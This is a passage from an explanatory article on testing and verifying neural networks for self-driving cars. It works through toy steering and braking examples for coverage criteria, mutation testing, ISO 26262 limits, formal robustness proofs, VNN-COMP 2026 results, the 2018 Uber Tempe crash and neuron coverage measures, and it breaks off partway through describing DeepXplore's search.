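# Verifying and Testing Neural Networks in Autonomous Driving with Coverage Criteria and Mutation Testing

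## Neural networks in driving software and the basics of testing

An autonomous vehicle is a car, van or truck in which software does some or all of the driving. Much of that software now consists of neural networks, which are mathematical functions with many adjustable numbers that a computer sets by working through recorded examples. Engineers have to test these networks because errors can hurt people, but the usual ways of judging the tests were designed for programs that people write line by line. Since 2017 researchers have adapted two of these methods to neural networks. Coverage criteria measure how much of a network, or of the range of its possible inputs, a set of tests exercises. Mutation testing measures whether the tests detect deliberate changes to the network.

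### The driving stack

Engineers call the complete driving software the stack. The classical stack has four stages. Perception turns readings from cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light) into a list of objects and lanes. Prediction estimates where other road users will go over the next few seconds. Planning picks a path and a speed, and control converts these into steering, throttle and brake commands. Separate teams can build and debug each stage, and the logs between stages help them trace failures. If the car failed to stop for a cyclist, an engineer can check whether the cyclist was on the perception stage's list. However, errors accumulate from one stage to the next, and a team can spend months improving a detection score with little effect on the driving.

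The opposite design replaces the stages with a single network. *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues, 2016) describes one, built at the chip maker NVIDIA, that takes the pixels of one front camera and returns a steering command. The team collected about 72 hours of human driving and paired each video frame with the driver's steering at that moment. They expressed steering as 1/r, where r is the turning radius in metres, so that driving straight gives zero instead of infinity. Ordinary driving contains few examples of recovering from a mistake, so they added artificially shifted or rotated frames, each paired with the steering that would bring the car back to its proper position in two seconds. They did not explicitly train the network to recognise road edges. On a typical drive in New Jersey the car steered itself about 98% of the time, excluding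 lane changes and turns from one road to another. The network is known both as DAVE-2, the name of the system, and as PilotNet, the name used in *Explaining How a Deep Neural Network Trained with End-to-End Learning* (2017).

Commercial stacks of 2025 and 2026 mix the two designs in different proportions. Tesla moved a long way towards the single network. MarkLines, an information service for the car industry, recorded a message shown on a Model Y's screen in April 2024, which said that one end-to-end network had replaced 300,000 lines of C++ code for city streets. Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, has conceded that the modular approach was much easier to debug. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* quotes his reason for leaving it, which was that human values are difficult to write as code. Tesla's *Q1 2026 Update* (2026) mentions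 a better vision encoder (the part that turns camera images into numbers for the rest of the network) and an upgraded stage of reinforcement learning (training by reward), but does not describe the layout of the whole system.

Waymo, the robotaxi company that began as Google's self-driving car project, has published more of its design. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes an encoder that fuses camera, lidar and radar data for quick reactions, and a second component, trained on language and images, that handles unusual scenes such as a burning vehicle in the road ahead. A decoder uses the output of both to predict what other road users will do and generate trajectories for the car. These components are trained end to end, but the model also outputs explicit objects and road elements, and a separate onboard layer checks each trajectory. This layer enforces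 physical limits and traffic laws. Testing it is complicated because it is itself AI-based rather than hand-written, as described in Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026).

That picture fits NVIDIA's current product somewhat better. In the Mercedes-Benz CLA, which a human must still supervise, NVIDIA uses an end-to-end network for the core driving and runs what it calls a classical safety stack in parallel. NVIDIA describes this second stack on its product page as safety-certified perception and planning.

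These are all the companies' own accounts, and each company has a product to defend. In an interview for Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), a Waymo vice president warned of the risks in competitors' single end-to-end systems. According to Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving*, Elluswamy contrasted Tesla with rivals that keep perception, planning and control separate, which is no longer a good description of Waymo. For a tester, the intermediate results a system outputs matter more than whether it is called end-to-end. A tester can compare explicit objects and lanes with what was actually on the road, but if the system outputs only a steering command, the tester can check only that command.

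### A steering network small enough to compute by hand

PilotNet has about 250,000 adjustable numbers, far too many to follow on paper. A toy version with two inputs will do. Suppose that a camera reports only x1, the brightness of the left half of the view, and x2, the brightness of the right half, both between 0 and 1. The road is paler than the grass beside it, so a brighter right half means that the road bends right. The whole network is four lines of code:

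```
h1 = max(0, x1 - x2)
h2 = max(0, x2 - x1)
h3 = max(0, x1 + x2 - 1)
steer = -20*h1 + 20*h2 - 20*h3
```

Each of the first three lines is a *neuron*. A neuron multiplies every input by a *weight* (here 1 or −1), adds the results and possibly a constant, and passes the sum through an *activation function*. The function here is ReLU, a common choice, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The result is the neuron's *activation*. Neurons that sit side by side and feed the next stage form a *layer*. Here h1, h2 and h3 make up a hidden layer. The last line is the output layer, which gives a steering angle in degrees, positive to the right. For x1 = 0.2 and x2 = 0.6, the activations are 0, 0.4 and 0, and the car steers 8 degrees to the right.

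PilotNet works the same way with nine layers. The first only rescales the image. The next five are convolutional, sliding one small set of weights across the whole image. In the last three, every neuron connects to every neuron in the previous layer. Bojarski and colleagues intended these last three layers to act as the steering controller, but they noted that feature detection and control cannot be clearly separated after end-to-end training.

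*Training* is the procedure that finds the weights. It starts from arbitrary values and adjusts them until the outputs come close to what human drivers did. Suppose that during training the weight on h2 in the last line is 15 instead of 20. For the image above, the network returns 15 × 0.4 = 6 degrees, while the human steered 8, so the squared error is 4. The slope of that error with respect to the weight is 2 × (6 − 8) × 0.4 = −1.6. The slope is negative, so increasing the weight reduces the error. With a step size of 0.5, the weight goes up by 0.8 to 15.8, and the output improves to 6.32. Gradient descent repeats this update for all weights over many images.

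The slope for the weight on h3 is 2 × (6 − 8) × 0 = 0, because h3 output 0 on this image. If every training image came from an overcast day, x1 + x2 never exceeded 1, so h3 output 0 on all of them. Training then never changed the weight, and −20 is the arbitrary value it started with.

### Tests, failures and faults

Developers keep some labelled recordings out of training and use them as a *test set*. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) used a public set of driving images with 101,396 samples for training and 5,614 for testing. The paper introduced neuron coverage, which is the share of neurons that at least one test activates above a set threshold.

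A test also needs an *oracle*, a way to decide whether the output is right. For recorded images, the oracle can compare the network's steering angle with the human driver's, allowing some tolerance. In simulation, Bojarski and colleagues used the car's position instead. Whenever the virtual car strayed more than a metre from the centre of the lane, the simulator logged an intervention and put the car back. They counted each intervention as six seconds of non-autonomous driving, so ten interventions in a 600-second run gave a score of 90% autonomy. The two oracles can give different results for the same network, since a steering error of two degrees may be harmless on one stretch of road and put the car over the line on another.

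Here is the toy network on three images, with the human's steering as the oracle:

| Image | x1 | x2 | h1 | h2 | h3 | Network | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: right bend, overcast | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 | +8° | +8° |
| B: left bend, overcast | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | −8° | −8° |
| C: right bend, sunshine | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.6 | −4° | +8° |

Image C shows the same road as image A with 0.4 more brightness on both sides, and the network steers the wrong way. This is a *failure*, a wrong output on a particular input. Pei and colleagues found a similar, real failure in a DAVE-2 network, which correctly steered left on one image but steered right, towards the guard rail, on a slightly darker copy.

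The *fault* is the defect that causes the failure. In ordinary software, it is usually a line of code that an engineer can identify and correct. In the toy network, one engineer might reasonably blame the weight of −20 and another the lack of sunny days in the training data. The first would change the weight, while the second would record more driving and retrain the network. A long list of failures may also come from a single fault, because h3 pulls the steering to the left in every scene where x1 + x2 exceeds 1. Pei and colleagues make a similar point about their own results, because anyone can produce more failing images by making tiny changes to one of them.

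If the test set had contained only A and B, the network would have passed. Testers therefore need a rule for deciding when a set of tests is thorough enough, called a *test adequacy criterion*. It usually consists of a list of goals and a percentage of goals met.

### Code coverage on a braking rule

For ordinary code the oldest criteria count which parts of the program the tests run. Take a rule for emergency braking, with the gap to the car ahead in metres and the speed in metres per second:

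```
brake = False
if gap < 20 and speed > 5:
    brake = True
```

| Test | gap | speed | gap < 20 | speed > 5 | brake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 15 | true | true | True |
| 2 | 50 | 15 | false | true | False |
| 3 | 10 | 3 | true | false | False |

*Statement coverage* is the share of statements that at least one test executes. Test 1 alone runs all three lines, so it reaches 100% coverage without checking any case in which the car should not brake. *Branch coverage* requires the tests to make each decision come out both true and false, so it also needs test 2.

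Tests 1 and 2 would still pass if the programmer had forgotten the speed condition. *Modified condition/decision coverage* (MC/DC) requires, for each condition in a decision, a pair of tests in which only that condition changes and the decision changes as a result. Tests 1 and 2 are such a pair for the gap, and tests 1 and 3 for the speed. Without the speed condition, the car would brake at car-park speed in test 3, and the tester would see the mistake. MC/DC needs at least n + 1 tests for a decision with n conditions, whereas testing every combination takes 2ⁿ. For ten conditions, that is at least 11 tests instead of 1,024.

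### Mutation testing on the same rule

Coverage measures which code the tests run, but not whether they would detect an error in it. Mutation testing checks this by running the tests on copies of the program, called *mutants*, that each contain one small deliberate change. The tests *kill* a mutant if at least one of them gives a different result on it than on the original program. The *mutation score* is the share of mutants killed.

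Changing one comparison sign at a time in the braking rule gives, among others, these four mutants:

| Original | Mutant | Tests 1–3 |
|---|---|---|
| gap < 20 | gap > 20 | killed by test 1 |
| gap < 20 | gap <= 20 | survives |
| speed > 5 | speed < 5 | killed by test 1 |
| speed > 5 | speed >= 5 | survives |

The three tests satisfy MC/DC completely but kill only 2 of the 4 mutants, a score of 50%. Both surviving mutants differ from the original only at an exact boundary value, which none of the tests covers. A test with a gap of exactly 20 and a speed of 15 kills the first survivor, and a test with a gap of 10 and a speed of exactly 5 kills the second. Whoever writes the first of these tests must also decide what the car should do at exactly 20 metres, which the original programmer may never have considered.

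Some mutants behave exactly like the original program, so no test can detect them. For example, if the speed sensor reports only whole numbers, changing "speed > 5" to "speed >= 6" has no effect on the program's behavior. Testers call these equivalent mutants. They lower the score however good the tests are, and removing them usually takes human effort. Mutation testing also assumes that tests able to catch small planted changes will catch programmers' real mistakes.

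### Code executed and neurons activated

None of the code criteria carries over usefully to a network. Tian, Pei and colleagues (2017) explain in *DeepTest*, a study of steering networks, that a conventional program expresses its logic in control flow, through if statements and loops, whereas a network's logic is in its weights. The code that runs a network is mostly multiplication and addition, and the same code runs for every image.

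Pei and colleagues found that, for most of the systems they tested, a single randomly chosen input executed 100% of the code while activating fewer than 10% of the neurons. They then ran ten random inputs through each of fifteen networks, three of them steering networks modelled on DAVE-2. Line coverage of the Python code was 100% every time, but the share of activated neurons was never above 34%, and in the steering networks it was 2.5%, 3.1% and 3.9%.

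Those last figures depend partly on a strict definition of activation. The experiment rescaled outputs to run from 0 to 1 where layers differed in range, and counted a neuron as activated only above 0.75. A lower threshold would have counted more neurons. Code coverage fails at any threshold, because it reaches its maximum on the first image and so cannot distinguish a careless test set from a careful one. The neuron percentage still has room to rise, but that is weak evidence that it measures test quality. Pei and colleagues nonetheless took the contrast between the two measures as evidence that the neuron percentage is a significantly better metric.

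The toy network behaves the same way. Image A executes all four of its lines, and because they contain no "if", branch coverage and MC/DC require no further tests. Adding image B doesn't change any code coverage score. However, h3, which has an untrained weight of −20, stays at zero in both tests.

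## Why learned components are hard to specify and verify

To *verify* a program in the strict sense is to show that it meets its *specification*, a statement, checkable independently of the software, of what output is correct for every permitted input. The braking rule has a specification that fits in a sentence. The toy steering network has only the images it learned from, and a real pedestrian detector is in the same position. The argument that engineers cannot verify such a component in the usual way has four premises:

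1. Verification compares software with a specification.
2. Nobody can write a complete definition of "pedestrian" in terms of pixels.
3. Training examples illustrate the task but do not define it.
4. Engineers cannot trace a network's weights back to requirements.

Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki make most of this argument in *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) and credit part of it to earlier work by Spanfelner and colleagues. All four premises hold up fairly well, but there are good objections to them, which determine how much engineers can still prove.

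### The premises and their objections

Verification needs a specification, but not a complete one. An engineer who hasn't decided what the braking rule should do at a gap of exactly 20 metres can still prove that it never brakes at 5 metres per second or below. Few ordinary programs have a complete specification either. Without one, engineers cannot prove that the network is right on every input, but they may be able to prove narrower properties.

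Defining "pedestrian" completely in terms of pixels looks hopeless. Even a 32 × 32 colour image contains 3,072 numbers, and if each can take 256 values, there are about 10^7,398 possible images. The definition would have to classify all of them, including images of people in wheelchairs, in costumes or half hidden behind vans. Salay and colleagues suggest that functions such as pedestrian recognition may be impossible to specify even in principle, because rules seem to capture human categories only partly and examples have to convey the rest.

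Developers can specify part of the task, but a partial specification may not catch missed detections. Salay and colleagues give the example that a pedestrian must be less than 9 feet (2.7 metres) tall, so software can discard anything taller as a false alarm. This rule is easy to check, but a detector that never reported any pedestrians would satisfy it. To catch a missed person, the rule would have to state what is enough to make something a pedestrian, and nobody knows how to write that. Seshia, Desai and colleagues addressed the wider problem of specifying neural networks in *Formal Specification for Deep Neural Networks* (2018), and *A Formalization of Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019), which cites them, concentrates on one partial property, robustness.

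A bolder approach is to have a second network supply the definition. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) proposes *specification networks*, which developers train to recognise a concept that they cannot write down. With a network that recognises stop signs, for instance, one could try to prove that the driving network slows down whenever the sign-recognising network detects one. The paper suggests that regulators or testing bodies such as Germany's TÜV might supply these reference networks. A specification network makes the property precise enough to prove, but the paper acknowledges that the method depends on the network being adequate. If it misses some faded signs, the proof does not cover them, and somebody still has to find out how often that happens.

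One can also write a requirement about the road instead of pixels, such as that the car must not hit anyone. This is a good requirement for the vehicle, and a simulator can check it because it has everyone's position. However, the requirement does not determine what the perception network should output for a particular image.

The toy network shows why examples do not amount to a definition. Because h3 is zero on images A and B, any weight on it fits both examples as well as −20 does, and the examples give no reason to choose one weight over another. On image C, however, a weight of 0 would give the correct 8 degrees to the right instead of 4 degrees to the left.

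A tester can estimate a network's error rate, with a margin, from enough randomly chosen images, even if those images don't define the task. But confirming a very low error rate takes many images. To be 95% confident that a network fails on fewer than one image in a million, a tester needs it to pass about 3 million independent images without a failure, because a network that fails at exactly that rate would still have about a 5% chance of passing them all. Successive video frames are far from independent. Salay and colleagues add that even a representative sample may contain too few safety-critical cases, because these are often rare.

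The last premise is about tracing code to the decisions behind it. In the braking rule, the condition "speed > 5" reflects a decision that the car should not brake at car-park speed, and an assessor can point to both the line and the decision, but there is no such decision behind the −20. Better methods for interpreting networks might help, but Salay and colleagues point out that retraining on slightly different data can change the internal structure arbitrarily, so an explanation of one version of a network may not fit the next. The stronger objection to the premise is that engineers can check what the weights do without understanding them, as the proof tools discussed below do by computing with the weights directly.

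### What ISO 26262 requires of software

These premises matter because the car industry's functional safety standard, ISO 26262, relies on specifications throughout. Functional safety concerns harm from malfunctions. Engineers first list hazardous events, such as the car failing to brake for a person ahead, and set a safety goal for each. They rate each event's risk using automotive safety integrity levels (ASILs), from ASIL A, the lowest, to ASIL D, the highest. Every requirement they derive from a goal inherits that goal's rating, and a higher rating requires more rigorous methods.

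Part 6 of the standard covers software and follows the V model of development. Engineers first refine the safety requirements into an architecture, then into small units, then into code, which forms the left side of the V. They then work up the right side, testing the units, the assembled software and finally the safety requirements. The model assumes that each step has a full specification that engineers can verify the next step against. An assessor can then trace a line of code back to the hazard it helps prevent.

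A training set breaks the chain because it is necessarily incomplete. Salay and colleagues, who studied the first edition of the standard from 2011, think that a requirement such as "identify pedestrians" can still be traced to a hazard, and that engineers can specify what data to collect and check the collected data against that specification. Salay and colleagues suggest using coverage as a substitute for completeness, as testers of ordinary software already do. This is one of the main reasons to want coverage criteria for networks, though it assumes that the criteria measure something relevant to safety.

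End-to-end networks cause a larger problem because ISO 26262 requires small components with clear functions, and a network that goes from pixels to steering has no separate units to specify or test. Salay and colleagues used Bojarski and colleagues' steering network as their example and recommended that the standard not encourage the end-to-end approach. Tesla has since moved a long way towards it.

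They also reviewed the 75 software techniques listed in Part 6, 34 of which apply to individual units. About 40% of those 34 made no sense for a learned component. For example, a ban on using one variable name for several purposes has no counterpart in a network. MC/DC is also of little use, because a network's code has hardly any decisions to cover. Black-box techniques applied unchanged, as did fault injection, an early technique related to mutation testing in which engineers break connections or change weights at random. But the highly recommended techniques that still applied were mostly for the lower risk levels.

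For components with a high ASIL rating, Salay and colleagues doubted that more or better training data could ever reduce errors enough. They recommended redundancy, such as several pedestrian detectors trained on different data, or a "safety envelope" that restricts the learned component to actions known to be safe. Waymo's separate layer for checking trajectories is similar, although it is itself AI-based. A follow-up report, *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018), adapted each requirement in Part 6 for supervised learning and proposed new ones to fill gaps. It still described the understanding of safe machine learning as in its infancy.

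### Proving something about every nearby image

*Formal verification* of a network means proving mathematically that a stated property holds for every input in a given set. A test covers one image at a time, while a proof can cover infinitely many. The property that researchers prove most often is *local robustness*. For a steering network f, a recorded image x, and two numbers ε and δ, it reads:

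```
for every image x' with |x'_i - x_i| <= ε for every pixel value i:
    |f(x') - f(x)| <= δ
```

This property requires that if no pixel value changes by more than ε, the steering changes by at most δ. For a classifier, the predicted class must stay the same instead.

For image A of the toy network, x1 = 0.2, x2 = 0.6 and the steering is 8 degrees. If ε = 0.05, x1 lies between 0.15 and 0.25, and x2 between 0.55 and 0.65. *Interval bound propagation* pushes these ranges through the network one layer at a time. The difference x1 − x2 is always negative, so h1 is 0. The sum x1 + x2 never exceeds 0.9, so h3 is 0 too. The value of h2 lies between 0.3 and 0.5, so the steering lies between 6 and 10 degrees, which proves the property for δ = 2.

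With ε = 0.15, simple intervals can't prove the property for δ = 6, even though it holds. The true range of the steering is 2 to 14 degrees, but the intervals put h2 between 0.1 and 0.7 and h3 between 0 and 0.1, which gives a lowest possible steering of 20 × 0.1 − 20 × 0.1 = 0 degrees. This combination can't occur, because the lowest h2 requires a dark right half and the highest h3 requires a bright one. Interval arithmetic misses this because it treats the two neurons as independent.

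*Linear bound propagation* keeps part of the connection by bounding each neuron with a linear function of the inputs. The input to h3's activation function is z = x1 + x2 − 1, which ranges from −0.5 to 0.1. On that range, the line (z + 0.5)/6 never lies below max(0, z). Substituting this line for h3 gives a lower bound on steering of 1 degree, which is better than 0 but less than the 2 degrees needed for a proof at δ = 6.

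*Branch and bound* gets the rest by splitting the problem where the bounds are loose:

- If x1 + x2 is at most 1, h3 is 0 and the steering lies between 2 and 14 degrees.
- If x1 + x2 is more than 1, the steering formula simplifies to 20 − 40·x1. Since x2 is at most 0.75, x1 must be more than 0.25, so the steering lies between 6 and 10 degrees.

Both cases stay within 6 degrees of the original 8, which completes the proof. Only one neuron needed splitting here, but n uncertain neurons can produce up to 2ⁿ cases, and most of the engineering in these tools goes into reducing that number.

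Solver-based tools search for an input that violates the property. They write the network as a set of constraints, with an either-or choice for every ReLU, and add the negation of the property, which here is that the steering is below 2 or above 14 degrees for some image in the range. If the solver shows that no such image exists, the property holds. If it finds one, that image is a *counterexample*, which a tester can run through the network. NeuralSAT, a tool from George Mason University, searches in this way and learns new logical clauses from dead ends. Solver-based and bound-propagation methods have largely merged in practice, since NeuralSAT computes bounds to discard impossible cases and several bound-propagation tools call a solver on smaller problems.

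### Results from the 2026 competition

An annual competition, VNN-COMP, runs these tools on common problems and hardware. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, list 13 tools and 24 benchmarks in the main track. The year before there had been 8 teams and 16 such benchmarks, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bound propagation with branch and bound on a graphics processor. It settled 3,164 of 3,373 problems, 1,982 with a proof and 1,182 with a counterexample. These are its results on some of the benchmarks closest to driving or to image recognition:

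| Benchmark | Parameters | Input values | Problems | Proved | Counterexample | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu (aircraft collision avoidance) | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| LinearizeNN (aircraft taxiing) | 203,000 | 4 | 60 | 59 | 1 | 0 |
| MetaRoom (small camera movements) | 0.5–7.4 million | 5,376 | 100 | 93 | 6 | 1 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 2,700–12,000 | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
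| CIFAR-100 (small photographs) | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| VGG16 (large photographs) | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

PilotNet's 250,000 parameters would be small by these standards. Verification tools have also improved quickly. Checking one property of the ACAS Xu networks, which advise pilots on turns, originally took between seconds and days, and some runs never finished. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 problems with a limit of 116 seconds each.

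However, the number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty. VGG16 has the largest network in the table and a perfect score, but its problems allow changes to anywhere from one pixel to all of them. The traffic sign networks are about a hundred times smaller, and no tool proved that any property held for them. These networks are binarised, meaning most of their weights are restricted to +1 or −1 to save energy and memory. Two of the three classify over 95% of German test signs correctly. Yet on the three images chosen for each network, α,β-CROWN found small pixel changes that altered the answer in 36 of 45 problems. Each counterexample is useful to a tester because it is a concrete failing image.

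The counts in the table are also a poor guide to how often a proof succeeds on ordinary images. The proposers of the CIFAR-100 benchmark removed images for which a simple method could already find a proof. Another benchmark is a better guide, because its proposer first ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images per network. One network, trained to make proofs easier, classified 83.5% of small photographs correctly, and the tool could prove that 66.0% were both classified correctly and robust to changes of 2 brightness levels out of 255. For a network trained for changes of 8 levels, the figures were 57.2% and 35.5%. A car company would not accept a perception network with 57.2% accuracy, even with proofs for some of the images it classified correctly.

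Verification tools can also be wrong. Ladner and colleagues recorded one incorrect result for the winner and 94 results for NeuralSAT that were incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample. Vibecheck, the runner-up, had none, although an AI coding assistant wrote most of it over two months. A subtler problem is that many proofs assume exact arithmetic, while the computer that runs the network rounds every result, so an answer very close to the limit may differ between the proof and the car.

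### Pixel changes and pedestrians

Even if the tools became fast enough to prove local robustness for any network, the proof would only compare the network's outputs with its output on the original image, which may itself be wrong. On image C, the toy network steers 4 degrees to the left on a right bend. With ε = 0.05, its steering stays between 2 and 6 degrees to the left, so it passes for δ = 2, just as it did on image A, even though every angle in that range steers the car the wrong way. A network that always steers straight ahead would pass for δ = 0 on every image.

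A larger ε does not fix this. To cover the change from overcast to sunshine, a tester might set ε = 0.4, since image C differs from image A by 0.4 in both values. But image B, the left bend, also differs from image A by 0.4 in both values, so a proof at this ε would require nearly the same steering on a right bend and a left bend. Any ε either excludes the sunny copy or includes a different road, because pixel distance does not reflect the differences that matter to a driver. A pedestrian in a dark coat at night may change only a few pixels slightly, while a passing cloud changes all of them.

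Researchers have tried describing the changes in physical terms instead. MetaRoom, which comes from indoor robotics, tests whether a classifier's answer stays the same when the camera moves slightly. The verification tools proved that it does in most cases, but the movements are tiny. One example is a hundredth of a millimetre, which a car at 20 metres per second covers in half a millionth of a second.

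Driving adds a further complication because the steering at one moment changes the next image. *Closed-loop verification* covers the whole cycle of camera, controller and vehicle over time, so it needs a mathematical model of how the vehicle's position produces an image. A generative network, which produces artificial images from a few numbers, can serve as this model. LinearizeNN uses a network that combines such a model with a controller for an aircraft taxiing along the centre line of a taxiway. The combined network takes the aircraft's sideways position, its heading error and two numbers for changes in the surroundings, generates the camera image internally, and returns a control command.

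Reducing thousands of pixels to four inputs makes the proofs feasible, and nine of the tools settled all 60 LinearizeNN problems. For each problem, the tools check whether the controller stays within a set margin of a simple linear formula over a small region of positions. An analysis of the aircraft's motion can then use the formula and the margin in place of the network. The competition tested only this check, not a whole taxiing run. In a similar benchmark for cars, a generator network produces images of a vehicle at a given distance ahead, and the tools check whether a second network recovers that distance to within a margin. The winner proved 8 of 21 cases and found counterexamples for 12, though a counterexample may be due to an error in the generator rather than in the second network.

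These proofs are much more relevant to driving than a bound on pixel changes, but their weak point is the image model. If the generator never learned to produce low sun on wet tarmac, the proof does not cover that condition. Someone has to compare the generated images with real ones, so the proofs still depend on testing.

### The crash in Tempe

A fatal crash in 2018 shows how hard it can be to tell a perception error from a missing requirement. On the evening of March 18, an Uber test vehicle in Tempe, Arizona, hit a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road away from any crosswalk. She died. The car, a modified Volvo, was driving itself at about 45 mph with a human operator behind the wheel. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents in the United States, reconstructed the car's data in the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated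 Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019):

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none |
| 5.2 | other | stationary |
| 4.2 | vehicle | stationary |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | alternating between vehicle and other | alternating between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | bicycle | stationary |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the next lane |
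| 1.5 | other | stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane |

The perception error is in the middle column. The sensors detected her in good time, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian. We would expect this kind of failure from the specification argument, since a person walking beside a bicycle falls between two categories.

The right-hand column has a different cause. Whenever the classification changed, the software discarded the object's earlier positions and predicted its path from scratch. She was walking steadily across the road, but without her earlier positions the software kept predicting that she would stand still or travel along the next lane. The missing requirement is that the software must keep an object's past positions when its label changes. An engineer could write this partial specification without defining "pedestrian" and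 check it with an ordinary test. Uber made this change after the crash.

The design also did not treat crossing the road away from a crosswalk as a possible goal for a pedestrian. The NTSB gives this as the reason for both the wrong classification and the wrong predicted path. But it also explains that the software could still predict such a crossing from a person's speed and direction if it kept classifying them as a pedestrian. The victim was never classified as one, so it is not clear that adding the goal alone would have helped. The omission was not due to ignorance, since Uber's training course prepared operators for jaywalkers and operators told investigators that they routinely encountered them.

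The timing suggests that the prediction failure was the decisive software failure. The system limited braking to 7 metres per second squared and its rate of increase to 5 metres per second cubed. Within those limits, a car travelling at 44.6 mph needs about 42 metres to stop, a distance it covers in 2.1 seconds at that speed. The sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, so a correct path prediction at any point in the next three seconds or so would have left room to stop. Uber later reran the crash in simulation with software from September 2018, which classified her correctly 4.5 seconds before impact and braked in time. But Uber had changed several parts of the system by then, so the rerun can't separate the effect of better classification from that of better prediction.

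The software detected the danger only 1.2 seconds before impact, and by design it then suppressed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because false alarms could otherwise make the car brake hard unnecessarily. The operator was supposed to take over, but the system did not alert her when the delay began. By the time the delay ended, the car could no longer avoid a collision within its braking limits, so the software sounded an alarm and planned only a gradual slowdown. The operator had been looking down for most of the last six seconds. The NTSB named her distraction by her phone as the probable cause and Uber's inadequate safety risk assessment as a contributing factor.

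The braking logic did what its designers intended, so a formal proof that the code matched its design would have succeeded but would not have kept the car from hitting her.

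## Coverage of neurons

Coverage is an attractive substitute for a specification because testers can measure it without knowing the right output. They run images through the network, record what the neurons output and count how many coverage goals the images have met. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025) surveys 89 papers on this kind of testing, the earliest from 2017. It explains that the approach assumes higher coverage makes finding errors more likely, and it lists the link between coverage and the aims of testing among the field's open problems.

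### Four neurons and three frames

For a network with a set N of neurons, a test set T and a threshold t, neuron coverage is:

```
(number of neurons whose output exceeds t on at least one test in T) / |N|
```

The formula in *DeepXplore* uses "for all" tests instead of the "at least one" used here, but the paper's text makes clear that a single test is enough to cover a neuron.

Suppose that a layer has four neurons, that each one's output ranged from 0 to 1 on the training data, and that the camera records three frames:

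| Frame | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0 |
| C | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0 |

With a threshold of 0.5, frame A activates neurons 1 and 3, so coverage is 50%. Frame B adds neuron 2, which raises coverage to 75%. Frame C activates neurons 1, 2 and 3, which A and B have already covered, so coverage stays at 75%. The network may still steer the wrong way on frame C, but a tester who kept only the frames that raise coverage would discard it.

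### Ranges, extremes and rankings

A threshold reduces each neuron to on or off. *DeepGauge* (Ma, Juefei-Xu and colleagues, 2018) defines five finer measures. Four are scored by counting goals, and the fifth is a plain number. *DeepGauge* first runs the training data through the network and records each neuron's lowest and highest output, called low and high here.

```
k-multisection    = sections that some test reaches / (k × |N|),
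                    after cutting each neuron's range [low, high] into k equal sections
boundary          = (neurons that some test drives above high
                     + neurons that some test drives below low) / (2 × |N|)
strong activation = neurons that some test drives above high / |N|
top-k             = neurons that rank among the k most active in their layer
                    on some test / |N|
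top-k patterns    = number of different combinations of top-k neurons across all layers
```

With four sections per neuron, the example has 16 goals. Neuron 1 is in its top section on both A and B, neurons 2 and 3 reach two sections each, and neuron 4 stays in its bottom section. That makes 6 of 16, or 37.5%. The other scores are just as easy to read off the frames:

| Measure | Goals | Met by A and B | Added by C |
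|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage (t = 0.5) | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| 4-multisection | 16 | 6 | 0 |
| Boundary | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Strong activation | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Top-2 | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Top-2 patterns | no fixed number | 2 | 0 |

Some of these goals may be impossible to meet. If the four neurons use ReLU, they cannot output less than 0, which is already their low value, so boundary coverage cannot exceed 50%.

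On the toy steering network, strong activation works as a coverage criterion should, because an unmet goal points the tester to a real fault. The low and high values of h3 are both 0, so only a sunny image can meet the goal for h3, and sunny images expose h3's untrained weight. Neuron coverage with a threshold of 0 leads to the same images.

Ma and colleagues tried their measures on handwritten digits and on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, but not on driving. With k = 1,000, the 10,000 standard test digits covered 68.5% of the sections in a network called LeNet-5, but only 14.9% of the strong activation goals. They then added 10,000 *adversarial examples*, which are images that an attack program has changed slightly to make the network fail, and tested four such programs separately. Multisection coverage rose to between 71.2% and 73.8%, and strong activation coverage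 to as much as 23.5%.

They took these increases as a sign that higher coverage may mean a higher chance of detecting defects. The evidence is weak, because each addition also doubled the number of tests, and they didn't test the effect of adding 10,000 ordinary digits instead. One attack, by Carlini and Wagner, didn't raise strong activation coverage on LeNet-5, so images designed to fool a network can evidently do so without driving any additional neurons beyond their usual range.

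### How DeepXplore searches for tests

Measuring coverage is easier than finding images that raise it. DeepXplore, the program that Pei and colleagues built around neuron coverage, changes existing images until they activate new neurons and make several networks disagree. The networks must do the same job but differ in design or training. The search works like this:

1. Take an unlabelled image x that all the networks put in the same class c.
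2. Pick one network j at random, which the search will try to turn against the others.
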